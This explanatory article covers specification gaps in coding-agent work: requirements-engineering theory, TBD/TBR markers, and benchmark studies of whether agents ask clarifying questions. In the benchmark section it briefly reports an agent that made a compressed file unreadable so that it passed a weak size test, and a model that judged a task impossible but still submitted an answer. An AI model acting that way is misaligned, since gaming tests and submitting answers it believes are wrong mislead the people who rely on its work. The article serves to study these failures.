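# Specification gaps in AI-assisted development: marking undecided requirements so that coding agents do not invent behaviour

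## What a specification gap is

A specification gap is any part of a program's desired behaviour that is missing, ambiguous or contradictory in the material its developer works from. The developer may be a person or a coding agent, which is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps with little supervision. A developer who reaches a gap can ask about it, stop work, or choose something plausible and carry on. In the last case, the program runs and looks finished, but it does some things that nobody asked for.

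A requirement is something the customer or user wants to be true once the software is in use. A specification describes how the program should behave so that the requirements are met, and it can be anywhere from one paragraph to hundreds of pages long. A ticket is a short entry in a team's work tracker that describes one requested change, and many teams have no other specification. An acceptance test checks whether the delivered software does what the customer asked for, usually by running it on an example.

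In spec-driven development, people first refine a written specification, and agents then generate a plan, a list of tasks and finally the code from it. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, which introduced an open-source toolkit called Spec Kit, divides the work into four phases (specify, plan, tasks, implement), and the user validates each before the next begins. Engineers call such a check a gate, meaning a condition that must be met before the next stage can start. In the first phase, the agent expands the user's short description into a detailed specification, so it can fill a gap before any code exists.

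### Three gaps in one ticket

Suppose that an online shop's tracker holds this ticket: "A customer can cancel an order and receive a refund."

One thing is simply missing, the cancellation period. A customer might have an hour, fourteen days, or until the parcel leaves the warehouse. The word "refund" is ambiguous, because it may or may not include the shipping charge. And two of the shop's own sources contradict each other: on the help page refunds are automatic, while under finance policy any refund above 100 euros needs approval. (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a test of whether agents ask for help, use the same three kinds.)

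Two developers, or two runs of the same agent, could deliver these programs:

```
# Program A
def cancel(order, today):
    if today - order.placed > days(14):
        return refuse()
    pay_back(order.goods + order.shipping)

# Program B
def cancel(order, today):
    if today - order.placed > days(30):
        return refuse()
    if order.goods > 100:
        return ask_finance(order.goods)
    pay_back(order.goods)
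```

Both satisfy the ticket, since each lets a customer cancel an order and receive a refund, but they behave quite differently on some orders.

| Order | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| €40 of goods, free shipping; customer cancels the same day | €40 at once | €40 at once |
| €110 of goods, €8 shipping; customer cancels on day 10 | €118 at once | €110, if finance approves |
| The same order; customer cancels on day 20 | Refusal | €110, if finance approves |

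The €40 order is a typical acceptance test case, and both programs pass it. The difference appears only when a customer with a more expensive order compares her bank statement with the help page. Gaps can also depend on one another. For an order of €96 with €8 shipping, whether finance has to approve the refund depends on whether "refund" includes shipping, so the shop cannot fully settle the contradiction without also settling the ambiguity.

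*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of difference to decide which questions a coding agent should ask its user. A question qualifies if it concerns required behaviour, if the text does not already answer it, and if programs written under two plausible answers give different outputs on at least one shared input. The shipping question qualifies because the outputs differ for the €110 order. It would not qualify if only the €40 order were tested, though Fang and colleagues note that failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none.

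### What is not a gap

Tickets leave out many details for good reason. This ticket also omits how many times the program should try a call to the payment provider before giving up, but the shop's owner is content with three attempts or five. This is a delegated choice, one that someone has deliberately left open and for which any reasonable option is acceptable. Results may still differ. If the provider is down for ten seconds, one program may succeed on its fifth attempt, while another may give up after its third and show an error. The choice is delegated because the people responsible accept either result.

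Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, proposes that in such cases a specification should deal with what crosses the boundary between the machine and the world, and the designer should decide what goes on purely inside the machine. But circumstances can justify exceptions. In his example, the programming language is normally the designer's choice, but if the customer has only Java programmers to maintain the software, "write it in Java" is a valid requirement. The retry count could also become a requirement if the payment provider locked out any shop after five failed calls, because the owner would then care about it.

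So nobody can distinguish gaps from delegated choices by subject matter alone, and they look alike in writing because both are omissions. An agent cannot tell from the ticket that the owner cares about the cancellation period but not about retries. It can rely only on general knowledge of shops.

Implicit requirements are different again. Nobody writes them down because any competent reader would infer them. For example, only the person who placed an order may cancel it, and an order gets only one refund, however often the program retries the payment call. A developer who breaks such a rule has made a mistake, even though the ticket didn't state it.

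The line between an implicit requirement and a gap is blurry. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, the sets of tasks used to score agents, distinguishes explicit requirements, implicit requirements that follow from the task text together with the documented behaviour of the existing code, and incidental choices that the task leaves open. A fair test may check the first two but not the third, because that would penalise a program merely for differing from the reference solution. Yao and colleagues concede that the boundary of the implicit requirements is not always sharp, because it depends on background knowledge that is not in the prompt. In one of their tasks, the program had to accept output destinations such as `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`, where a colon separates the format from the file. The reference solution handled file names that contained a colon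 themselves, but many of the agents' solutions did not. Yao and colleagues attribute this to an underspecified prompt, which seems right, though a strict reviewer might have called it an ordinary edge case that a good engineer should have handled.

Finally, there are gaps that nobody has noticed yet. For example, nobody may have asked what should happen if the customer's card has expired since the purchase, or if half the order has already shipped. These are specification gaps too, but a person or agent must notice a gap before putting a gap marker on it. A gap marker is an explicit sign in a specification, ticket, model or code that a particular point is undecided, like the TBD ("to be determined") and TBR ("to be resolved") of requirements engineering. Easterbrook argues that specifications are always imperfect, that analysis can reduce the risk from missed requirements but never to zero,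 and that for many projects the cost of a near-perfect specification would outweigh the benefit.

### What exactly is incomplete

It can be hard to say what would make a ticket complete. The classic answer comes from "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Zave says their framework makes it possible to determine exactly what it means to finish requirements engineering successfully.

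They work with three sets of statements. In the short definitions of the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary taken from the paper, a requirement expresses what the customer desires of the project. A domain assumption (or statement of domain knowledge) describes the environment as it would be "without or in spite of the machine". A specification also expresses something desired, but in a form that a programmer can implement directly. Writing R for the requirements, K for the domain knowledge and S for the specification, the central condition is

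K, S ⊢ R

which means that the requirements follow logically from the domain knowledge and the specification taken together.

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, explain the formula to students with a park that charges one dollar for entry. The requirement is that nobody enters without paying and that anyone who has paid may enter. The specification is that a turnstile's barrier is unlocked if people have inserted more coins than the barrier has made turns. Meeting the requirement also depends on domain knowledge, namely that the fence is too high to jump and too deep to burrow under. If that were false, people could get in for free even though the turnstile worked perfectly.

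Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the five conditions under which Zave and Jackson regard the work as finished. Somewhat shortened, they are:

1. The customer has accepted each requirement in R, and has accepted R as a whole as expressing everything they want from the project.
2. Each statement in K is true of the environment.
3. S constrains only the machine, in terms of events that the machine shares with its environment, and does not refer to the future.
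4. R follows from K and S.
5. K and S are consistent with each other.

With these in hand one can say what is wrong with the refund ticket, and the answer differs for each of its gaps.

The first gap is the missing period. A specification for the shop might read: when the customer presses "Cancel" within N days, send the payment provider a refund request for amount X. Nobody has supplied N. An agent can write 14, and condition 4 may then hold, because this specification, together with the fact that the provider pays out on request, implies that a customer can cancel and receive a refund. Condition 1 fails, because R does not yet express everything the shop wants. No proof or test derived from R can reveal this, since it checks the program only against R, so code that fills the gap with a guess can pass every check and still be wrong.

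The ambiguous word gives one sentence two possible sets of requirements. Program A satisfies the set in which a refund includes shipping, and Program B satisfies the set in which it doesn't. The shop's owner approved the sentence, but nobody asked which set she meant.

If K and S are consistent, whatever follows from them is consistent too. A set R that contains both "every refund is automatic" and "a refund above €100 waits for approval" is inconsistent if such a refund can occur. R therefore cannot follow from K and S, and no specification can meet all five conditions. Someone with authority has to withdraw or amend one of the two statements. A developer who delivers working code anyway has in effect withdrawn one on the shop's behalf. Program A ignores finance policy, and Program B ignores the help page.

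Incompleteness in K is different because the missing information is a fact. For example, a developer can check the payment provider's documentation to see whether it accepts refund requests six months after a purchase. The cancellation period is a decision, so if it is not in the files, either somebody has it in their head or nobody has made it, and the developer cannot find it by reading further. Mistakes about K can still do a lot of harm. Easterbrook describes a door that unlocks for a valid password, which may protect an office well enough but fail completely in a care home where residents share their passwords because they cannot remember them.

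Nobody carries out such proofs for a refund ticket, and Godfrey and colleagues call even their textbook argument about a traffic light "hand-wavy". The account is useful here because it shows which part is incomplete, and therefore whether to look something up or get a decision.

### How questions used to close gaps

Human developers resolved many such gaps without anyone writing them down. A programmer building the refund feature might reach the line that computes the amount and ask a colleague in finance whether the refund includes shipping. A question like this, which asks the person responsible to settle a gap, is a clarifying question. The programmer would then put the answer in the code, often without updating the ticket.

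Jama Software, which sells requirements tools and so has an interest in the point, notes that developers who cannot get the information they need interpret the requirements themselves, and not always correctly. *The Specification Spectrum*, from Imperial College London, describes guesswork as a long-standing part of programming. Engineers who use someone else's library have long had to guess how it behaves from a sparse README and a few function signatures, and now the machine has to guess what the human wants.

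An agent works faster than a developer and may lack the developer's background knowledge. It can take seconds to write the line that computes the amount and minutes to deliver the whole feature, so there are no days of half-finished work during which a question might come up. A developer who has been at the shop for two years may remember last winter's dispute about shipping charges. An agent works from the files, tools and messages that people give it, and as GitHub points out, an organisation's rules on security, compliance and design are often in someone's head, in a wiki that nobody reads or in scattered chat threads.

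The reviewer then receives complete code that uses the number 14, where the agent should have asked a question. If the agent tells nobody that it chose 14, the choice is a silent assumption. If it writes "assumed a 14-day cancellation period" where a person will review it, the choice is a recorded assumption, and the reviewer can correct it in a minute. GitHub gives the example of the prompt "add photo sharing to my app", which leaves the model to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements. Some guesses will be wrong, and the developer often will not find out which until deep into the implementation. The figure is rhetorical, but the worry about late discovery is widely shared. Fang and colleagues likewise argue that later development builds on the assumption, so correcting it takes steadily more work. Once the shop's confirmation emails, monthly accounts and customer-service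 scripts all treat shipping as refundable, correcting the refund amount means changing all of them as well as the original line of code.

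## What coding agents do with unmarked gaps

An agent has to notice an unmarked gap before it can ask about it. Asking is easy, since Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool for putting questions to the user, and OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor have interactive modes. Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI argue that agents rarely use these features at the right time. In April 2026 they published HiL-Bench to measure the problem.

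### Measuring whether an agent asks

HiL-Bench consists of 300 tasks. In half of them the agent changes a real codebase, and in the other half it answers a question by writing an SQL query. Trinh and colleagues took the tasks from two existing benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and BIRD, choosing ones that the best models solve about 85% of the time when they have all the information. Annotators then removed or obscured three to five pieces of information per task, creating 1,131 gaps in total. About 42% are missing information, 36% ambiguities and 22% contradictions. In one task the agent has to count "quick pit stops", but nobody has defined "quick". In another it has to produce statistics on schools in northern California, but the schools named in the request are in the south.

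Each task had to read like a real ticket, so the annotators could not leave a placeholder such as TODO where they had removed something. They also could not remove anything an experienced developer might guess. Removing the retry count from the refund ticket would break this rule, because three retries is a common default. A missing value had to be something like an exact colour code or a timeout in milliseconds.

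Besides its usual tools, the agent has `ask_human`, which accepts questions in plain English. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, responds in place of a human, using a list of the planted gaps and their answers. If the question targets one of the gaps, the tool returns the answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers several gaps gets only one answer. When Trinh and colleagues compared the model's judgments with those of human annotators, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

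An agent can ask too little, or it can ask so much that its user would rather do the work alone. The main score, Ask-F1, takes both into account. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a planted gap, and recall is the share of the planted gaps that the agent resolves by asking. Then

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each hit a different gap. Precision is 4/50, or 8%, and recall is 4/5, or 80%. Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. The ordinary average of the two rates would be 44%, which would overrate an agent whose other 46 questions hit no gap. An agent that asked only five questions and hit the same four gaps would score 80%. The formula has a loophole, because a second question about the same gap still counts as relevant and so does not lower precision.

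### What the models did

Each model had three attempts at a task and passed if any of them succeeded.

| Model | Passes with full information | Passes when it must decide whether to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
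| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| **SQL tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 passes 69.1% of the software tasks with full information and 9.4% when it must decide whether to ask. Every model's pass rate falls by at least 50 percentage points in both halves of the benchmark. Trinh and colleagues suggest that this decision is harder in software tasks because models know so much general engineering practice that they fall back on a common pattern, whereas an unfamiliar business term in a SQL task is easier to recognise as undefined.

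Pass rates understate how well the agents ask questions, because an agent passes a task only if it resolves every gap. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each of four independent gaps will resolve all four in only 13% of attempts. Recall is a better measure, and on software tasks it lies between 24% and 36%. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of 1.5 questions per software task, against 3.6 planted gaps, so it could not have done well however good its questions were. Opus 4.6 asked 4.7, which would have been enough, but roughly three in four did not address a planted gap.

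These results may not fully carry over to ordinary work. HiL-Bench includes a task only if reference models that could not ask questions passed it at most 5% of the time. It therefore contains almost nothing that an agent could get right by guessing, and it cannot be used to estimate how often silent assumptions do harm in practice. The simulated human also differs from a colleague, because it answers at once, always has the answer, and rejects vague questions that a colleague would have tried to help with.

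The models date from early 2026, and scores have changed since. On the fuller leaderboard in the same paper, Claude Opus 4.7 passes 15% of the software tasks. GPT-5.5 passes 32%, with a recall of 55%, which is a large gain over GPT-5.4 but still leaves almost half of the gaps unresolved.

Trinh and colleagues also used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs, and found that the model families failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom detected a gap. On SQL tasks, most of their reasoning failures came from adopting a wrong premise and applying it consistently, and giving them the option to ask hardly changed this. In one run, the business documents stated that a column called `economic_resilience` did not exist in the production database, but GPT-5.4 still took "stable economic conditions" in the request to mean that column and ran the query.

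Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length, using two to five times as many tokens as the other models, but often never took the decisive step. Sometimes it wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible and submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues found such behaviour in 45% of one category of its failures, but that is only nine of twenty runs, and it had nobody to ask in those runs. With `ask_human` available, the count was eight of twenty.

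For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the tool made a bigger difference. Among its tool-use failures on SQL tasks, the share in which it never made the decisive call fell from 56% to 18%, while the share with a wrong call rose from 38% to 82%. Trinh and colleagues conclude that access to a human prompts Gemini to act, but mostly incorrectly. But the total number of these failures fell from 50 to 17, so runs that never made the decisive call fell from 28 to 3, and runs with a wrong call also fell, from 19 to 14.

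### Gaps that appear only during the work

Having the agent ask its questions before it starts may not avoid these problems. Trinh and colleagues tested something close to this on the SQL tasks by giving Opus 4.6 the task description and the `ask_human` tool, but no access to the database, its documentation or the business rules. Recall fell from 61% to 11%. It fell least for contradictions, which often appear in the task text itself.

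An agent can find the contradiction in the refund example only by opening both the help page and the finance policy. The experiment covers one model and one kind of task, and the annotators had hidden some of the gaps in the database documentation, where an agent without access could not have seen them. But real gaps are often in such places too, so a round of questions at the start is unlikely to catch most of them.

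### How often a guess is right

HiL-Bench excludes gaps that a developer might fill by guessing, so it doesn't measure how often guessing works. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measures this for prompts in general. The researchers drew up 60 plausible requirements, twenty each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements and omitted the other ten. The researchers then checked the outputs against all twenty, using scripts and a language-model judge that agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

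A requirement counted as guessed if at least 98% of the outputs met it even though the prompt did not mention it. This happened in 41.1% of cases. The rate was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations. One example in the paper is a warning about the weather, and in the refund ticket, another would be what to do about an expired card. The strongest of the three models, OpenAI's o3-mini, did only slightly better than average, at 44.7%.

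A correct guess was also fragile. When the researchers varied the rest of the prompt, the results for an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much as for a stated one. When they compared successive versions of the same models, accuracy on an unstated requirement fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt did not include that requirement.

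In Yang and colleagues' setting, the model runs inside the finished product, so any change in its defaults reaches users directly. Code that an agent has already written doesn't change when the model does, but the instability matters again if a team regenerates the code from its specification, as spec-driven development encourages. A new model version might then turn an unstated 14-day cancellation period into 30 days, although nobody has edited the specification.

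Writing down every requirement can also make models less likely to meet each one. The models met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt contained one, but with 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. Newer models probably handle long lists better. All of these figures come from a small set of requirements and from models of 2024 and early 2025, and hardly any of the work involved agents writing code, so the percentages are at best a rough guide for coding agents. The weakness on conditional requirements seems more likely to apply to coding agents too, since people tend to forget to mention those cases.

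### Two agents, two guesses

When developers split a job between several agents, two agents can fill the same gap differently. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, tested this with 51 Python classes, which are units of code whose functions, or methods, share the same data. He gave half of each class's methods to one agent and half to another, joined the results, and ran the class's existing tests. He also reduced the specification in four steps, from full descriptions with examples to just method names and parameters.

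The joined code passed 58.2% of the tests on average with the full descriptions, compared with 24.6% with bare names. When a single agent wrote the whole class, the pass rate fell from 88.6% to 55.8%. One full description included the instruction to add a position "to the job_listings list", and both agents used a list. The shorter version was only "Publish positions", so each agent could choose how to store the positions. If one agent stores them in a list and the other looks them up in a dictionary, the class fails, even though each half would work with a matching partner.

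Customers who order a recruitment program don't care whether it uses a list or a dictionary, so for a single agent this is a delegated choice. Two agents that share the data can still use either, but they must both use the same one, so splitting the work creates a question that the customer never needed to answer.

The single agent had another advantage, because it could see the constructor, the method that sets up the shared data, and the pair could not. To separate the two effects, Chacón Sartori ran all four combinations. These are the average shares of tests passed over the four levels of detail:

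| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Splitting the work between two agents lowers the score by 15.7 percentage points even when both see the constructor, a drop he calls the coordination cost. Hiding the constructor from a single agent lowers the score by 11.2 points, which is the effect of missing information. Together these account for 27 of the 31 points between the best and worst conditions. The remaining four arise because missing information hurts two agents more than one.

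The coordination figure needs caution because the researcher told one agent always to store data as lists and the other always to use dictionaries. These instructions stood in for the different habits that agents might pick up from different prompts or projects. He argues that the instructions did not cause the loss, because it persists when both agents see the same constructor and are told to preserve it. But the agents still had the opposing instructions in that condition. The experiment therefore shows what happens when two agents have conflicting defaults, but not how often agents would have them without being told to.

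He also asked a third agent to merge pairs of incompatible drafts. It reached 52.7% with only the method names and 88.9% with the full specification, about as good as a single agent working from that specification. Adding a list of the conflicts between the drafts made no difference when the agent had only the method names, and lowered the result to 82.3% when it had the full specification. The merging agent may have just rewritten the class from the specification, in which case the drafts hardly mattered. Either way, the list was of little use because it identified the conflicts but not how to resolve them.

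### What agents leave out

A requirement that the agent leaves out is harder for a reviewer to spot than a wrong guess, because there is nothing in the code to find. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code with Opus 4.6 translate twelve features of a shopping-mall management system from Visual Basic 6, a discontinued language, into C#. The agent translated each feature in one pass without human feedback. Alves, who maintains the old system, had listed 331 business rules and database operations that the new code should reproduce.

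The agent reproduced 70% of them, including 92% for simple features and 47% for the two most complex. Six of the 100 failures were bad implementations, and the other 94 were omissions: 42 belonged to neighbouring functions such as reports and data imports, 22 were individual database operations, 20 were individual rules and ten were connections to other modules. For example, certain purchase requests in the old system needed a manager's approval, and the program emailed the manager. The new version recorded every request as open without requiring approval or sending an email.

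Alves and colleagues found that the agent usually translated explicit rules, such as a validation with its own method, but tended to miss implicit ones. An implicit rule might be a filter in a screen's loading code that hides brands whose number is not above zero, or an optional parameter that removes electricity from a list of consumption types. How explicit the rules were sometimes mattered more than the size of the feature. The agent got 92% of the rules right for a feature of about 4,200 lines that kept its rules together, and 67% for one of about 900 lines. They advise stating important restrictions explicitly instead of leaving the agent to infer them.

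The answers were in files the agent could read, so these were not specification gaps. If anything, this makes the result more worrying, because an agent that overlooks a written rule is unlikely to notice one that nobody wrote down. The study covered one system and one agent, with a single run per feature. Deciding whether two rules are equivalent takes some judgment, though a second engineer agreed with Alves on 93% of the business rules.

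Security requirements are often implicit too, and ordinary tests rarely check them. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security-related tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps or roles. In 1,030 runs, they confirmed 170 cases of code that passed the functional checks but still contained a vulnerability. The agent left out a necessary protection in 82 of these cases (48.2%). In 52 it introduced a new weakness, and in 36 it attempted a defence that an attacker could get around.

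The agents most often kept a dangerous call that was already in the code. One agent, for example, had to repair a program that built a system command from user input. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables but left the command unchanged. In 22 other cases a whole safeguard was missing, typically one that the existing code gave no sign of. Eight of the nine failures for weak encryption were omissions, and the fix there is usually to replace one well-known call with another.

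In frameworks that divide the work between several agents with different roles, an omission could start in the plan. In one task, a planning agent listed the steps for reading a file and formatting the reply, but did not restrict which folders a user could read from. The engineering agent carried out the plan as written, and the reviewing agent approved the code after checking that it did everything in the plan. Of the 115 failures in multi-agent frameworks, 31 happened this way. The same could happen with the plan in spec-driven development.

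Running the same task on a second framework would often not have helped. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced the same type of vulnerability, and on four tasks six of the seven did. All of them ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, which may explain much of the agreement, so two agents that make the same guess may only share a default. The figure of 170 in 1,030 is not an estimate of how common such failures are, because the model was small and is now old, and because Bai and colleagues picked their tasks to find varied failures. In some tasks the prompt named the vulnerability to be fixed, so those omissions were failures to follow an explicit instruction.

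### Why guessing pays

The way people score coding agents partly explains this. Nearly all benchmarks run a fixed set of tests and count the task as solved if the code passes. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that makes a lucky guess then scores the same as one that asked to be certain. Most benchmarks don't provide anyone to ask anyway. An agent with a one-in-three chance of guessing the shop's cancellation period scores a third of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by stopping to ask. If the €40 order is the only test case, any reasonable guess gets full marks.

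Yao and colleagues measured how much fixed tests miss. They took 4,487 solutions, written by recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each solution, an auditing agent compared the code with the task's requirements and wrote new tests for whatever the original tests did not cover. It kept a new test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it. A second agent then removed tests for behaviour that the task did not require.

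Of the 4,487 solutions, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of these tests. These failures lower the success rate across all 8,862 attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%. The share of rejected solutions was 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified, which uses tests from real projects, and 43.5% for DeepSWE, whose makers wrote new tests specifically to avoid weak ones. In one DeepSWE task, the original test checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. An agent made the file small enough by cutting off its end, which made it impossible to decompress.

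That agent was gaming the test, but other agents had only overlooked a case, and both kinds of failure receive the same score. Yao and colleagues tried to exclude failures caused by underspecified tasks, but found this difficult. They also built a less resource-intensive version of the audit that applies each new test to every solution of the same task. It rejected many more solutions, but the full audit confirmed only about half of those rejections. They attributed the disagreement mainly to underspecified prompts.

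None of this proves that scoring causes the guessing. Benchmarks measure finished models, and what developers reward in training matters more. Trinh and colleagues say that current training optimises for completed tasks and users' preferences, and that neither objective penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which they changed the reward. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

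The model earned 0.3 for each question that hit a planted gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, an agent that asks five questions and finds three gaps scores 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4, or 1.45, while an agent that asks nothing scores zero. Working code adds nothing to the score. In such a task, a hit adds 0.3 plus a quarter and a miss subtracts 0.1, so a question needs only a 16% chance of being relevant to be worth asking.

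After training on 120 tasks, the model improved in both precision and recall on 30 tasks it had not seen, and passed more of them. Training on SQL tasks alone improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it could not resolve alone. That may be right, but 30 tasks are few, and the same simulated human answered the questions in training and in testing. Some of the gain, including the transfer between task types, could come from learning what sort of question the simulated human accepts.

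## How requirements engineers mark what is undecided

Engineers who specify spacecraft, aircraft and large software systems often have to start writing before all the decisions have been made. Where a value is missing, they write TBD, "to be determined". If the refund ticket read "a customer can cancel an order within TBD days and receive a refund", a developer would know that there will be a time limit and that nobody has chosen it yet. The original ticket doesn't mention a time limit, so a developer has to think to ask about one before noticing that it is missing.

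### TBD, TBR, TBS and TBC

Organisations differ in which of these abbreviations they use and how they expand them. The acronym list in NASA's *System Engineering Handbook* has two, TBD and TBR ("to be resolved"). TBD replaces a missing value, and TBR follows a provisional one, as in "14 days (TBR)". The *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023) from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), a professional society, expands TBD as "to be defined" and TBS as "to be specified", and uses TBx for all such markers. Other engineers read TBS as "to be supplied", usually by the customer or another outside party. European space projects commonly mark a provisional value TBC ("to be confirmed") rather than TBR.

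Even NASA marks undecided requirements inconsistently. In its *R045*, an entry on the risks of incomplete software requirements, TBR stands for "to be reviewed", and TBC also appears.

| Marker | Meanings in use | What stands in the text |
|---|---|---|
| TBD | to be determined, to be defined | No value |
| TBS | to be specified, to be supplied | No value; sometimes an outside party has to provide it |
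| TBR | to be resolved, to be reviewed | A provisional value that may change |
| TBC | to be confirmed | A provisional value that awaits someone's agreement |

The differences can mislead developers. One who reads "14 days (TBR)" as "to be reviewed" might expect a routine check of a settled number, when the writer was only guessing. A project therefore needs to define its markers in its glossary.

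Choices left to the developer need a separate marker. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist in the same handbook, covers the similar case of "don't care" conditions, whose values make no difference. Writers should state these conditions explicitly and check that the value really is irrelevant. The refund specification could likewise say that the program may try a failed payment call any number of times from three to five, so that a developer knows they can choose within that range without asking.

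### The rule in IEEE 830

The classic rule about TBDs is in IEEE 830, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' voluntary recommended practice for writing software requirements specifications (IEEE, 1998). Under its demanding standard of completeness, a specification contains every significant requirement, defines every term, and defines the program's response to every kind of input, valid or invalid, in every situation that can occur. For the refund feature, this would include an expired card and a half-shipped order.

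Any specification that contains a TBD is by definition incomplete. IEEE accepts that a TBD is occasionally necessary, but the writer should then add four pieces of information:

1. why nobody knows the answer yet;
2. what someone has to do to get it;
3. who is responsible for that;
4. by when.

The reason a requirement is undecided determines how to resolve it. If nobody has asked the shop's owner about the cancellation period, an email may be enough. If the sales and finance departments disagree about it, somebody has to call a meeting. If the period depends on a courier contract up for renewal in June, nobody can settle it in April.

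IEEE also recognises that some details are impossible to settle at the start, such as all the screen layouts of an interactive program. Writers can leave these open, but they should specify as much as they know and note that the rest is incomplete. Later changes should go through a formal process that leaves a complete record and lets people look up the superseded text.

IEEE now lists IEEE 830 as superseded by ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard first published in 2011. The standards bodies confirmed the current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), in April 2025. Both standards treat requirements with open markers as incomplete, but IEEE 830 mentions only the TBD, whereas under 29148 a complete set of requirements contains no TBD, TBS or TBR. Teams may resolve these markers in several rounds, within a period that depends on the risks and on what other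 work is waiting.

INCOSE has almost the same rule and connects it to the baseline, which NASA defines as an agreed set of requirements, designs or documents that people can change only through formal approval. INCOSE allows TBx markers during analysis and drafting but keeps them out of baselined requirements, especially when the baseline is part of a contract, except in exceptional circumstances. If a marker remains, the agreement with the supplier has to state who will resolve it and when. This matters because a supplier who has agreed a price for "a refund within TBD days" can ask for more money once the customer names the number.

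### A blank or a best estimate

NASA advises writers to use as few TBDs as possible. It is better, in the agency's view, to write down a best estimate and mark it TBR, together with the rationale, the action needed to resolve it, the person responsible and the date. The shop could record its missing cancellation period either way:

```
AS A TBD

REF-07   The shop shall refund any order that the customer
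         cancels within TBD-03 days of purchase.

TBD-03   Why open:     nobody has asked the shop's owner
         To close:     finance estimates the cost of 14 and
                       30 days; the shop's owner chooses
         Responsible:  head of sales
         Due:          12 June, before coding starts

AS A TBR

REF-07   The shop shall refund any order that the customer
         cancels within 14 days (TBR-03) of purchase.

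TBR-03   Rationale:    our largest competitor allows 14 days
                       from delivery
         To close:     finance estimates the cost of 14 and
                       30 days; the shop's owner chooses
         Responsible:  head of sales
         Due:          30 June, before the feature goes live
```

With the TBR, a developer can finish the feature, and a tester can check that the program accepts a cancellation on day 14 and refuses one on day 15. The tester cannot write either check with the TBD, but the developer can still build most of the feature by having the program read the period from a settings file and refuse to start while the setting is empty.

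The rationale in the TBR also exposes a mistake. The competitor counts its 14 days from delivery, but the requirement counts them from purchase. A reviewer who sees the two lines together can spot the mismatch immediately, but could not have found it from "14 days" alone.

An agent might have silently chosen the same 14 days and written identical code. A TBR records the assumption and assigns it a responsible person and a deadline. An agent's note saying "assumed a 14-day cancellation period" has neither, so it works only if somebody happens to review it in time.

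NASA's advice suits measurable quantities better than decisions. An engineer who estimates the mass of a battery can look at similar batteries, will probably be wrong by only a few per cent, and can leave a margin for the error. A developer has little evidence about what cancellation period the shop's owner would choose. No estimate lies halfway between refunding the shipping charge and keeping it, and any provisional answer to the conflict between the help page and the finance policy means ignoring one of them. The checklist mentions estimating only "a value", and a blank seems safer for the shipping charge and the policy conflict.

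### From the log to the decision

A long specification can contain dozens of markers, and someone reading one chapter won't see those in the others. NASA therefore wants a complete list of TBDs and TBRs kept with the requirements. Engineers often call this a TBD log. It can be a table at the back of the document, a spreadsheet or a set of tickets. For example, MSE's *issues from sys codr review of 2018* is an issue-tracker project that lists the open TBCs and TBDs in the requirements of a planned telescope in Hawaii. Some of its TBCs may exist only because a higher-level requirement was unconfirmed. The shop would have the same problem if its confirmation email included a cancellation period that was still provisional.

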